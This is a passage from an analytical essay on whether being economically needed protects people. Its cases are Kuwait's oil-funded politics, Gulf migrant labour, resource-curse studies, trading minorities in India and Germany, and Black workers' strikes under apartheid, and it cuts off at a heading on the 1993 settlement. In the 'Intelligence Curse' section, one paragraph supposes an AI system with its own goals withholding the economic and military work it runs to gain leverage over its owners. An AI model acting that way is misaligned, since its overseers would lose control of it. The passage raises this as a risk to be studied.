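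The parliament then survived for two decades after American forces removed Saddam Hussein in 2003, although the Iraqi threat had receded. Herb attributes this to institutions creating their own supporters. Kuwait had a class of politicians who owed their careers to elections, and many citizens were proud of a parliament that their neighbors lacked. The parliament's main supporters had also changed from the merchants to a middle class with state jobs. These voters received money from the government and paid it almost nothing, the reverse of the taxpayers in Bates and Lien's model.

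Kuwaitis voted in 2022, 2023 and 2024, although *Kuwait electoral rollercoaster*, an article from the Euro-Gulf Information Centre, had suggested before the 2020 election that Kuwaiti democracy might be entering a period of stability. In May 2024, weeks after the last of these elections, the emir Mishal al-Ahmad dissolved the Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, which allows him to rule by decree. His government has since taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marriage. Half a century of habit and pride had made the Assembly hard to close, but its voters had no taxes to withhold when the emir closed it.

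### Needed workers whom employers can replace

Citizenship matters so much in the Gulf because most workers there don't have it. Foreigners make up about two thirds of Kuwait's population and nearly all of its private-sector workforce. Herb put citizens at just above 10 percent of the population in the United Arab Emirates. These countries depend on foreigners to build the towers, clean the hospitals and drive the buses. Yet foreign workers have no vote, and governments in the region have given them no guaranteed part in any decision.

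The sponsorship system, known as kafala, ties a worker's right to live in the country to an employer. In its strict form, workers cannot change jobs without their employer's permission, and they risk deportation if they quit or strike. Several Gulf states have loosened these rules since 2009. The workers come from many countries and often arrive in debt to recruiters, and millions of other people would take their jobs. Employers can therefore replace any of them, and no group of them controls a chokepoint.

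About 400,000 Palestinians lived in Kuwait before the Iraqi invasion, and many had taught in its schools or staffed its ministries for decades. The Palestinian leadership sided with Iraq. Most of Kuwait's Palestinians fled during the occupation or had to leave after it, and only a few tens of thousands remained. Kuwait recruited Egyptians, South Asians and others to replace them. Saudi Arabia drove out more than 700,000 Yemenis in 1990 for a similar reason. Both economies suffered some disruption, but neither government had to invite the workers back.

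Foreign workers have gained a little by acting together. In 2008 thousands of Bangladeshi cleaners in Kuwait went on strike over wages of a few dollars a day. The government announced a minimum wage for cleaners on state contracts, but it also deported about a thousand of the strikers, who therefore never received the higher pay.

Being able to leave helped the pearl merchants of 1910 because they chose when to go and took the boats with them. Leaving doesn't help a cleaner whom the police deport, because the cleaner doesn't choose to go and another cleaner can do the same work.

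### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Kuwait is one small country with an unusual neighbor, so political scientists have looked for a general pattern. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. The link also held outside the Middle East. He estimated that relying on oil as much as Kuwait or Nigeria did would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not.

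Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil governments may tax lightly and spend freely, so people demand less of them. They can also pay for stronger security forces. And oil wealth may not bring the education and skilled jobs that help people organize.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons can mislead. Oil states may differ from other states in lasting ways that explain both their dependence on oil and their lack of democracy. A weak state, for example, may rely on oil because no other industry works there. Haber and Menaldo assembled data on 168 countries from 1800 to 2006 and tested whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. Countries generally did not, and in many of the tests more resource income went with more democracy.

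Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using the same data. Haber and Menaldo had assumed that oil's political effect was the same in every period, but until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalized the industry, as Kuwait did in 1975, and the money went to rulers. When Andersen and Ross let the effect differ before and after this change, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980.

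The reply fits the theory of dependence well, because oil replaces taxpayers only when the ruler gets the proceeds. But it leaves only a few decades of data, in which few countries went from having no oil income to depending on it. It also concerns autocracies that failed to become democratic. There is much less evidence that oil destroys existing democracies, and an established democracy that stopped needing its citizens would be a closer parallel to what people fear from AI.

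### Generous and neglectful oil states

Autocrats with the same oil income can treat their subjects very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person from 1995 to 2014. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people still lived in abject poverty.

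Eibl and Hertog would expect an oil ruler to neglect his subjects by default, because he earns little from their health or education. They argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman, for example, came to power in 1970 during a Marxist-led rebellion in the south. On this view, Oman's ruler gave his subjects clinics for the same reason that Kuwait's gave merchants land deals. Neither ruler needed these people's money, but both had reason to fear what they might do if they got nothing.

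Norway got a good result in a different way. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest bureaucracy and an active press, when companies found oil there in the 1960s. It has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. A study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

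But Norway doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing its people, because oil supplies about 30 percent of the state's revenue and the rest depends largely on Norwegians' work and spending.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this reasoning to AI in their 2025 essay series, The Intelligence Curse. They start from the premise that states and large firms care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can affect who holds power by voting or threatening revolt. Once AI can do people's jobs better and more cheaply, the first reason disappears. Governments would then get their revenue from taxes on AI companies, and firms would get theirs from the output of their AI systems. Neither would earn a return on schools, wages or support for the unemployed.

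Drago and Laine argue that teachers may not be safe from this even if many parents would prefer a human one, because it is unclear who would pay for the school. In rich countries, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift toward a revenue mix like Saudi Arabia's, where oil supplies about 75 percent.

They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse, partly because AI doesn't run out. An oil state also still needs people to pump the oil, run the offices and guard the palace. Gulf rulers have met much of that need with foreigners they can deport, and AI and robots could eventually meet all of it.

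Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time. They see two ways to escape the curse: institutions strong enough to share the proceeds, as in Norway, and technology that keeps people economically useful. They don't count on the threat of revolt, which worked in Oman. A ruler who gives way under threat can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap drones may make revolt hopeless.

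Some of Drago and Laine's evidence is weak. They contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where about 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion in minerals. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including colonial rule and two wars in Congo. The $24 trillion is also still in the ground, so no government could spend or steal it. And by Drago and Laine's own figures, Congo gets about a third of its state revenue from mining, nearly the same share as Norway gets from oil. Dependence on resources therefore can't explain why one country is rich and the other poor. Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a much fairer comparison because their governments had a similar incentive to neglect people, yet the outcomes differed.

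Kuwait also complicates the argument, since its ruler enriched the people whose taxes he no longer needed. If AI made its owners rich enough, keeping everyone else comfortable might cost them as little as the merchants cost the emir. Drago and Laine answer in The Intelligence Curse that greed has no natural limit, and that a state which spends on its people may fall behind one that spends everything on AI. The strength of this answer depends on how fiercely states compete. Kuwait's rulers could afford to be generous partly because Britain and then the United States protected them, so they never had to spend everything on an army. Governments racing each other in AI might not be able to afford the same generosity.

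The comparison with oil also assumes that AI would remain a passive resource. Whoever controlled Kuwait's wells received the income, because oil cannot disobey or bargain. Drago and Laine think humans will probably control the main sources of wealth "at least for a while," and their argument is mainly about that period. But an AI system that ran a country's economy, offices and army would do the work that merchants, clerks and soldiers used to do. If it had goals of its own, it could withhold that work as they did. Its owners would have nobody else to turn to, and would be in the same position as Mubarak when the pearl merchants sailed for Bahrain.

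## Trade between religious communities in India and Germany

When groups live side by side, one may attack another or drive it out. Several economists have studied whether this is less likely when a group is useful to its neighbors. They have far better records than historians of early Rome, but they measure riots, killings and expulsions rather than political power, and a group can live in peace for centuries without any share in government.

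### What Muslim traders supplied

In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), the economist Saumitra Jha studied Hindus and Muslims in the old ports of South Asia. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated shipping between India and the Middle East. Their advantage came from the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, which drew so many people that it became the largest textile market in the world. Only Muslims could take part, so Hindus who wove cloth needed Muslims to sell it there.

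Hindu merchants could not easily copy this service. A trading network becomes more valuable to each member as it grows, so a rival network would have had to be enormous from the start. On land, they could take over one stage of a long route and sell to the next trader along it, but a ship has to make the whole crossing. Nor could anyone take the network by force, because a mob could empty a trader's warehouse but could not seize his contacts in Cairo or Yemen.

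Zayn al-Din al-Malibari, a Muslim cleric writing in 1528, found it remarkable that the Hindu chiefs of India's southwestern coast treated Muslims so well when Muslims made up less than a tenth of the population. He linked this treatment to the growth that Muslim trade had brought. Farther north, the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni had sacked the Hindu temple town of Somnath in 1026 and killed a great many people, and Indians still cite the attack as a cause of hatred between the two religions. Yet in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he would settle in the neighboring port.

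### When robbery pays

In Jha's model, a town has locals and outsiders, and the outsiders can leave more easily. Anyone can work, move away or attack someone else. Whether an attack benefits the attacker depends on what the victim was supplying.

Suppose a weaver earns 20 a year selling cloth in his own town, and 50 when a foreign shipper takes it to Mecca. The shipper keeps goods worth 60 in his warehouse. If the weaver robs him, foreign shippers stop coming, so the weaver gains 60 once but loses 30 every year. By the third year he is worse off than if he had left the shipper alone. But a local shipowner who robbed the foreigner would gain the same 60 and also be rid of a competitor.

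Even the weaver may turn to robbery if he earns too little from the trade. If the only shipper has stockpiled goods worth 200 and pays so badly that the weaver earns 25 instead of 50, robbery brings in 200 and costs the weaver 5 a year, so his losses would take forty years to equal his gain. Famine also makes robbery more tempting, because a weaver who may not live until spring has little reason to worry about next year's sales.

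The ports mostly avoided this because any Muslim could enter the trade, even a recent convert with no relatives in it. Traders competed for Hindu cloth, so the weavers received some of the profit. Muslim traders also paid commercial taxes and gave money for local waterworks and even for Hindu temples.

### Fewer riots, centuries later

Jha identified 59 towns that had been medieval ports and counted the riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1850 to 1950. About 10 percent of these towns had at least one riot, compared with 42 percent of other towns. But only 17 percent of the other towns with a natural harbor had one, so being on the coast may explain part of the difference. After Jha adjusted for distance from the coast and other features of geography and medieval history, the old ports were still about 25 percentage points less likely to have had a riot, and they had about a fifth as many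 riots. From 1950 to 1995, they had roughly half as many as similar towns. The old ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, which researchers usually associate with more violence.

Traders may have picked towns whose people were already tolerant. Jha used the shape of the coast to check this. Monsoon storms made sheltered inlets valuable to medieval ships, and 81 percent of the medieval ports lay near one. An inlet would attract traders, but there is no reason to think it would make residents more tolerant. Comparing towns that became ports because of an inlet with similar towns that had none should therefore isolate the effect of trade. The results point in the same direction as the main comparison, but many are not statistically significant, so they add only modest support.

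Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy what Muslim traders did, had more riots than similar towns, so wealth from trade was not enough to keep the peace. Ports that were busy in 1907 were no more peaceful than other towns. Thirteen medieval ports had few riots even though they had silted up by 1901 and no longer had any shipping to protect.

### How the peace outlasted the trade

The Portuguese reached India by sea in 1498, and by the early eighteenth century they, the Dutch and the English had ended Muslim dominance of the ocean trade. The riots in Jha's data begin more than a century later. His explanation is that people in the ports had built customs and organizations that kept working after the original reason for them was gone.

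Some of these customs kept the two groups in different occupations. Craftsmen often took apprentices only from their own community. Under a rule called kaala-paani, or "black water," Hindus who sailed overseas lost their place in their caste. Hindus in Gujarat, in western India, did not widely follow this rule until Muslim control of the sea had begun to weaken. Jha suggests that the rule may have been a response to growing competition. If so, people used the taboo to preserve a division of labor that no longer arose on its own.

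Other organizations distributed wealth more widely or gave Hindus and Muslims practice in working together. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community descended from Hindu converts, pay for clinics that also treat non-Bohras, and they send relief to people of either religion after riots. Many Bohras sell goods such as hardware and glassware, which high-caste Hindus traditionally avoided handling. The Bohras' religious leader can decide what a member sells. When a Bohra shopkeeper in Mombasa, Kenya, asked to switch from hardware to food, the leader told him to stay in hardware.

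The Bohra leadership left the inland city of Ahmadabad around 1657 to escape religious persecution, and later made the port of Surat its headquarters. The two cities are less than 140 miles apart and have similar shares of Muslims. Ahmadabad was founded as a capital, and its Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the court's patronage. They lived in separate walled enclosures and barred the gates at night. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, more than 324 people died in 24 days of rioting in Ahmadabad, while Surat saw much less violence. But in December 1992, rioters killed well over a hundred people in Surat, mostly in newer industrial districts full of migrants rather than in the old city, where the customs had developed.

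A survey of 14,820 urban households in 2005 suggests that the division of labor has lasted. In districts governed from a medieval port, Muslims made up about 18 percent of the urban population but nearly 40 percent of small traders. They were about as wealthy as their non-Muslim neighbors, and seven percentage points less likely than Muslims in other cities to report a lot of conflict in their neighborhood. The survey can't establish that trade reduced conflict, since peace also makes it easier to run a shop. Any protection was also limited, because most of the old ports had had at least one riot by 1995.

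### When Protestants began to lend money

In Germany, Jews had a special role as moneylenders but later lost it. The medieval Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, but from 1215 it in effect allowed Jews to do so at moderate rates. Guilds kept Jews out of many other trades, and Jewish men were more likely than their neighbors to be able to read and calculate. In a set of town histories covering 1350 to 1519, 71 percent of the entries on Jewish occupations concern moneylending or insurance.

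The Protestant Reformation began in 1517. Martin Luther disliked lending at interest but made allowances for it, and John Calvin defended it with few exceptions. Protestants also promoted schooling, which gave more Christians the skills needed for banking. The Church tightened its ban on lending at interest in Catholic regions. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, found that persecution of Jews became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones after the Reformation, and that the change was greater in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders.

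In a 2018 draft, Becker and Pascali recorded whether each of 1,298 cities killed or expelled Jews in each century from 1300 to 1700. They compared the change in Protestant cities after the Reformation with the change in Catholic cities over the same period, which removes lasting differences between cities and any trend that affected them all. Relative to Catholic cities, Protestant cities became 5.2 percentage points more likely to attack or expel Jews in a given century, a large change given that the average over the whole period was 13 percent. Before the Reformation, the cities that would stay Catholic persecuted Jews more often. In the sixteenth century, persecution declined in those cities and rose in the Protestant ones.

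Other evidence is consistent with this. Becker and Pascali used a computer program to classify more than 88,000 books by title, and found that anti-Jewish titles became relatively more common in Protestant cities. In nineteenth-century Prussia, Jews had a smaller share of banking in Protestant counties than in Catholic ones, and anti-Semitic parties won more votes in the Protestant counties.

Luther's influence is the obvious alternative explanation. Late in life he urged rulers to burn synagogues and expel the Jews, and his followers might have done so without any commercial motive. But he wanted every Jew expelled, whatever their occupation, so his influence alone doesn't easily explain why the change was concentrated in cities with Jewish lenders. Becker and Pascali concede that they can't rule out that his readers directed their anger mainly at Jews in those cities, since he also attacked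 Jews for usury.

Jews had never been the only moneylenders. Italian lenders known as Lombards worked in the Rhineland, and rich Catholic families such as the Fuggers lent to rulers and disguised the interest. The Reformation increased existing competition, and that earlier competition may be one reason persecution had been common even when Jewish lenders were most needed.

### The Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed about 40 percent of the population in five years. Many Christians accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells, and massacres followed. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019) asked in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions* whether towns that relied on Jewish services were less likely to take part.

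Their 2017 working paper covers 124 cities that had a Jewish community and a known plague death rate. About half of them persecuted their Jews, but cities that lost more people to the plague were less likely to do so. Jedwab and colleagues think these cities had the greatest need to keep useful people when their own survival was in doubt. A badly hit town may also have had fewer people able to organize an attack. But among cities with similar death rates, persecution was less likely where Jews lent money or served merchants, which is what we would expect if cities spared Jews because they needed their services.

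The protection was weaker in towns near places where Christians had earlier accused Jews of murdering children or desecrating the communion wafer. It was also weaker where the plague first arrived around Epiphany or Easter, when Christians were more inclined to blame Jews for the death of Jesus. Cities that persecuted their Jews grew more slowly over the following centuries. If the persecution caused this, those cities harmed themselves, and the prospect of that harm was not enough to stop them.

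### Copying the service

In both India and Germany, a minority was safer while it supplied something the majority could not supply for itself. Spain, which expelled its Jews in 1492, fits the same pattern. Jha points out that many Spanish Jews had already converted to Christianity, some by force, and that these converts could do the administrative work for which rulers had once depended on Jews.

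By this reasoning, a group is safest when it supplies something others can neither learn nor take, such as a place in a large trading network. Skills offer less protection because others can learn them in time, and land and machines offer the least because an attacker can seize them. Most of what people could offer an AI system falls into these two weaker groups.

The two countries also differed in who took over the work. In India, European shippers replaced the Muslims. Hindu weavers got a new carrier for their cloth but did not become shippers themselves, so they had no new reason to want their Muslim neighbors gone. In Germany, Protestants took up lending themselves. This difference may help explain why peace lasted in the Indian ports while hostility rose in Protestant cities within a century. An AI system that learned to do people's work would be more like the Protestant lenders, since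 it would be doing work it had once needed people to do.

### Needed and resented

Minorities have often been attacked while the services they supplied were still badly needed. The Chinese in Indonesia and South Asians in East Africa ran much of the local commerce, and both suffered violence or expropriation. If being needed can itself cause resentment, it is a much less reliable protection than one would expect from the Indian ports.

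Jha argues that these minorities lacked a way to share the gains from trade. Their networks ran on family and community ties, so few outsiders could join and a small group kept much of the profit, like the single shipper who paid the weaver badly. Some minorities paid rulers for protection, which gave the rulers a reason to allow occasional attacks to keep the payments coming. German rulers, who collected special taxes from Jews, had the same incentive.

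Jha presents the Ismailis, a Muslim community related to the Bohras, as an exception in East Africa because they refused to bribe politicians and paid for services that everyone could use. But when Idi Amin ordered Uganda's Asians to leave in 1972, the Ismailis were expelled too. The expulsion badly damaged Uganda's economy, but Amin could give the Asians' shops and houses to his supporters at once, while the damage to trade fell on the whole country and took longer to appear.

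Moneylenders are especially vulnerable because their customers gain directly if the lenders disappear. A loan is much easier to seize than a trading network, since the borrower already has the money. In Strasbourg in February 1349, before the plague had reached the city, townspeople burned hundreds of Jews. The city then cancelled the debts owed to them and divided up their cash.

Becker and Pascali describe research by Irena Grosfeld and colleagues on the western part of the Russian Empire where Jews had to live. Crop failures there did not lead to pogroms in calm times. When a crop failure coincided with political turmoil, pogroms broke out in the places where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade. Jha's model allows for this, because people who doubt that there will be a next year have less reason to protect a supplier. During the Black Death, though, the towns in the worst trouble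 were more likely to spare their Jews. A crisis can evidently make a minority either more valuable or more tempting to rob, and none of these studies offers a reliable way to predict which.

### Shares in the economy before an Israeli election

A minority's usefulness can restrain its neighbors only if those neighbors notice what they would lose. Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, tested a similar idea in a randomized trial before Israel's election of March 2015. They assigned 1,036 Jewish Israeli voters to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, or vouchers to buy assets, worth about $50 or $100. Another 309 voters received none. Each week, for up to seven weeks, people with assets could trade up to a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision.

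The researchers sent no political messages and asked about politics in separate surveys, so that participants would not connect the study with politics. When they later asked participants what the study was about, only one mentioned the election.

Offering people assets raised the share voting for parties that wanted to restart peace talks with the Palestinians by 4 to 6 percentage points, from 25 percent in the control group. It lowered the share voting for parties skeptical of talks by 4 to 5 points, from 36 percent. The control group had only 309 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The effects on voting intentions lasted at least a year, and $50 in assets had almost as much effect as $100.

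People who had cashed out before election day changed their votes at least as much as those who still held assets, so they were not voting to protect an investment. Jha and Shayo conclude that following the market taught people how much conflict costs the whole economy. Participants became more willing to accept concessions for peace and expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy.

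The trial shows that a small stake in the economy can make people more aware of what they would gain from peace. It does not test dependence, because no participant relied on a Palestinian supplier who could stop selling to them. Israeli assets also changed votes about as much as Palestinian assets, and a person can learn from the Tel Aviv stock exchange that war is expensive without needing anyone on the other side.

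## Black labor and the end of white rule in South Africa

White and Black South Africans needed each other, but for most of the twentieth century white people ruled by force. White people, roughly an eighth of the population by 1990, owned most of the farmland and nearly all the large companies, while Black people did most of the work. Under apartheid, the system of racial separation that the National Party built after winning the 1948 election, Black South Africans had no effective vote.

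The table shows how many people the main sectors employed near the end of white rule. The 1996 figures are census data from Statistics South Africa's *Economic sector amongst the employed aged 15 - 65 years by province*. The number of miners is from The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa mine strike is also test of political wills*, and the estimate for domestic workers is from Country Studies' *Employment and Labor*.

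| Sector | People employed | Date and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 1,120,000 | 1996, all races |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 814,000 | 1996, all races |
| Domestic work | over 800,000 | early 1990s |
| Construction | 555,000 | 1996, all races |
| Gold and coal mines | 545,000 | 1987, Black miners only |

Gold alone earned about half of the country's foreign exchange, and there were far too few white workers to dig it.

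The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, had its own reason to want a deal. It hoped to govern a modern economy whose owners, engineers and senior officials were nearly all white. If they left or stopped cooperating, it would inherit a much poorer country.

### Why employers used force on workers they needed

For decades, the need for Black labor led to tighter controls on Black workers instead of better terms. Pass laws required Africans to carry a document showing they had permission to be in a white area, and in many years the police arrested hundreds of thousands of people for breaking these laws. Gold miners lived in company-run barracks called compounds and went home when their contracts ended.

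An employer who badly needs workers can offer them more money or stop them from leaving. The higher the wage they could otherwise demand, the more he saves by stopping them. The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, used this reasoning to explain serfdom in Russia. Before 1550 Russian peasants were free to move, and a hundred years later they were serfs. Moscow was fighting long wars and paid many of its soldiers in land, which was worth little without people to farm it. Peasants were leaving for better soil that Russia had just conquered along the Volga. Landowners who competed for the remaining peasants would have had to pay them nearly everything they produced, since a peasant could earn that much on his own farm. The government therefore took away the peasants' right to leave. Domar's general rule is that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners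 who don't work, but never all three.

South Africa's mines had a similar problem, because Africans who could live by farming had little reason to dig for gold underground. Laws passed in 1913 and 1936 limited African landownership to about 13 percent of the country, and taxes payable only in cash pushed men into wage work. The mining companies recruited jointly so that they would not bid against each other, and they also hired in neighboring countries. Bromberger (1978) cites a shortage of 69,000 laborers in the gold mines in 1952, which in an ordinary labor market would have raised wages. But African gold miners' earnings averaged 225 rand a year in 1911 and 209 rand in 1971, both in 1970 prices. Their pay rose steeply only in the mid-1970s, after the gold price had jumped and Malawi had stopped sending workers.

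The mines needed labor to be cheap as well as plentiful. Times Higher Education's *The collapse of a contradiction* reports the historian Charles Feinstein's view that gold mining would probably not have survived the early twentieth century if it had paid Black workers better. Farmers paid even less. Knight (1977) observes that when farmers complained of a labor shortage, better-paid work seems to have been available elsewhere, but the law restricted where Black workers could go and what jobs they could do.

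Domar could explain why employers wanted to use force, but not why they sometimes failed to get their way. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) modeled an employer who chooses how much to spend on coercion. A worker accepts any job worth at least ū − g, where ū is what she could get elsewhere and g is the harm the employer can do to her if she refuses. In bargaining terms, the employer pays to lower her disagreement point. This lets him offer her a smaller reward for success. Because a worker who tries harder succeeds more often and so earns the reward more often, force saves him the most when he wants a lot of effort. He therefore uses more force when her output sells for a high price, and less when she has good alternatives.

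A shortage of workers raises both the price of what they produce and what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a peasant produces goods worth 60 for a landlord and could earn 50 in a town. A plague then kills many other workers. If the peasant's output is now worth 100 and the town pays 60, the gap between the two grows from 10 to 40, and the landlord has more reason to use force. If the town pays 95 instead, the gap shrinks to 5, and the landlord has less reason to use force than before the plague.

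This may explain why the Black Death was followed by freedom for peasants in western Europe and by harsher serfdom in much of the east. In the west, peasants could go to towns that were short of workers. In the east, towns were few and weak, and western buyers paid well for the landlords' grain. Domar admitted that his theory did little to explain why serfdom did not return to England. He suggested that English landowners could not unite to restore it because those who had lost the most peasants wanted other landlords' peasants to be free to move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer the contrast between east and west as a plausible application of their model but do not test it. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, later applied the model to 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance, lords used more coercion where labor was scarcer relative to land, though the effect weakened as land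 became more plentiful.

South African employers were united in a way that English landlords were not, and the state had already removed most of the workers' alternatives. When people can neither leave nor stop work, those who need their labor have a reason to coerce them, as has happened with migrant workers in the Gulf.

### How Black workers became able to strike

In early 1973 African workers in Durban began walking out of brickworks, textile mills and docks. By the end of March close to 100,000 had gone on strike, about half of all the Africans employed in the city, according to South African History Online's *1973 Durban strikes*. They had no legally recognized unions, so the police had few leaders to arrest, and so many workers would have been hard to replace. The government did silence Richard Turner, a university lecturer who had designed a study of the strikes, and his colleagues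 had to publish *The Durban Strikes 1973* without his name.

Factories were also harder to run by force than mines or farms. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coerced workers have little reason to learn skills that are useful only to their current employer, because becoming more productive gives the employer more reason to coerce them. This is a much bigger problem for an employer who needs machine operators than for one who needs people to carry rock.

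The government appointed a commission under Nic Wiehahn, a professor of labor law, and in 1979 began to let Black unions register and use a new industrial court. The government hoped legal unions would deal with pay and stay out of politics, but they grew quickly. Black miners formed the National Union of Mineworkers in 1982 and held their first legal strike in 1984. On October 1, 1986, 250,000 of them stopped work to mourn the victims of a mine disaster (EBSCO's *South African Black Workers Strike* gives the figure).

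The Congress of South African Trade Unions united many of the new unions in 1985. By September 1987 it claimed more than a million members, as the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Black Unions Lead Fight Against Apartheid* reported. An estimated 1.5 million workers had stayed home for two days that May during the whites-only election. The government was using a state of emergency to suppress protest in the Black townships, and had driven much of the United Democratic Front, a coalition of 750 anti-apartheid groups, underground. It also detained union officials, but the unions kept working. One of the Front's leaders said employers wanted the unions to function because they had to negotiate with somebody. When the government proposed stricter labor laws, a major employers' federation warned it against a crackdown and said union politics would continue until Black people had an effective say in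 running the country.

The miners' strike of August 1987 tested the limits of this power. The union said more than 340,000 miners walked out, while the Chamber of Mines, which represented the companies, said no more than 240,000 did. The union wanted a 30 percent raise. The companies had already imposed raises of 15 to 23 percent and refused to go higher. After nearly three weeks they began mass dismissals, and Anglo American, the largest company involved, fired at least 36,000 people. The union then accepted the companies' pay offer, along with better vacation pay and death benefits (Los Angeles Times' *Mineworkers’ Strike Ends in S. Africa*). At least nine miners died during the strike.

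Outside estimates put the companies' lost revenue at up to $15 million a day, while the strikers lost at least $2.5 million a day in wages. The companies needed the miners' labor, but they could hold out much longer than the miners could without wages. They had reserves and could later mine the gold left in the ground in August. The miners had no known strike fund, and the companies could threaten to replace them.

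Bobby Godsell, who handled labor relations for Anglo American, hoped that both sides would now recognize their "inevitable interdependence," and he did not treat the result as a victory. Another executive told the Los Angeles Times that children protesting in the streets had been scary, but their fathers going on strike was "truly frightening."

### What changed the minds of business owners

*Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), by the political scientist Elisabeth Wood, gives the leading account of how this pressure ended white rule. Wood compares South Africa with El Salvador, where a civil war between a landowning elite and a guerrilla movement with wide peasant support also ended in democracy. In both countries the rich depended on the state to keep labor cheap by force. They feared democracy because a majority could tax their wealth and abolish the controls that produced it. South Africa's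 English-speaking business owners and Afrikaner politicians disagreed about much else, but they agreed on denying Black workers the vote and restricting their movement.

Wood argues that long unrest broke this alliance. Strikes spread in the early 1970s, protests followed the police shooting of schoolchildren in Soweto in 1976, and the townships rose again between 1984 and 1986. The government could contain each wave but not prevent the next. For example, if business owners earn 80 a year under repression and would keep only 65 under democracy, after higher wages and taxes, they will support repression. If strikes, boycotts and lost investment reduce the 80 to 50, they will be better off under democracy, even if their opinion of majority rule hasn't changed.

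The unrest also produced leaders the government had to negotiate with, because only they could call it off. Since the two sides produced most of the country's wealth together, peace would give them more income to divide. Wood thinks this is why they could reach a deal when many other civil wars drag on. The poor got political rights and accepted a market economy, and the rich accepted elections in return for constitutional protection of their property.

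*Capital Accumulation and Macro Policy in South Africa* gives some independent support for the first part of this argument. It found that political instability accounted for most of the fall in investment in the 1970s and 1980s, regardless of how profitable companies were. It is harder to show that worried business owners then changed the government's mind. Both of Wood's main cases ended in settlements, so they can't show how often economic interdependence fails to produce one.

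Only some of the losses in Wood's account came from dependence. Strikers withheld their labor and boycotters refused to buy goods, but saboteurs and guerrillas caused damage directly.

The need for Black labor was also weakening. The World Bank found that the number of Black people looking for work had grown faster than the number of formal jobs for about twenty years, and unemployment rose above 20 percent. The mines laid off more than 200,000 workers between 1987 and 1993. Domar's theory suggests a less flattering reason why business owners gave up on coercion. Owning people becomes pointless when workers are so plentiful that a free one costs little more than a serf's upkeep. Wood likewise notes that employers in market economies can rely on unemployment to discipline workers. Many employers may no longer have needed the pass laws by the time the government repealed them in 1986.

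Abundant labor would explain letting workers move, but not letting them vote. Peasants whom landlords freed because labor was abundant usually remained poor and powerless. Black South Africans had unions and a mass political movement that could still shut down much of the economy, even if companies could have done without many individual workers.

### Debt, the Cold War and new leaders

Foreign lenders and governments also hurt the white economy. In 1985 Chase Manhattan and other banks refused to renew short-term loans, and South Africa suspended repayment of part of its debt. The United States imposed broad sanctions the next year. The theory of dependence explains little about why foreigners sided with Black South Africans, and without their pressure the government might have held out longer. But the lenders and foreign governments acted during the township uprising and the emergency that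 followed it, so Wood treats sanctions partly as a result of the unrest. It is probably impossible to say how much of the economic damage came from foreign pressure and how much from the unrest.

The end of the Cold War explains the timing of the government's concessions better than the strikes do. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and in February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the bans on the ANC and the South African Communist Party and released Nelson Mandela. The ANC was losing its Soviet backing, and white voters had less reason to fear a communist takeover. But the end of the Cold War doesn't explain why the chairman of Anglo American led a group of executives to meet ANC leaders in Zambia in September 1985, when few people expected the Soviet bloc to collapse.

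Military stalemate is a weaker explanation if it means that the two armies were evenly matched, because the ANC's guerrillas never came close to defeating the state. Joe Slovo, a Communist leader and former chief of staff of the guerrillas, wrote in 1992 that the ANC was not "dealing with a defeated enemy" (quoted in Dixon 1992, *Winning democracy in South Africa*). Slovo also thought that the government could no longer rule in the old way. Although it could win any battle, it could not make millions of people work, study and pay rent as usual.

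Individual leaders mattered for the timing. De Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, faced the same strikes and sanctions but kept the ANC illegal. De Klerk replaced him in 1989 and reversed that policy within six months. In a March 1992 referendum, 69 percent of white voters voted to continue the negotiations. Many of them were not business owners, and poorer whites had a lot to lose because apartheid had protected them from Black competition for jobs.

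### The settlement of 1993

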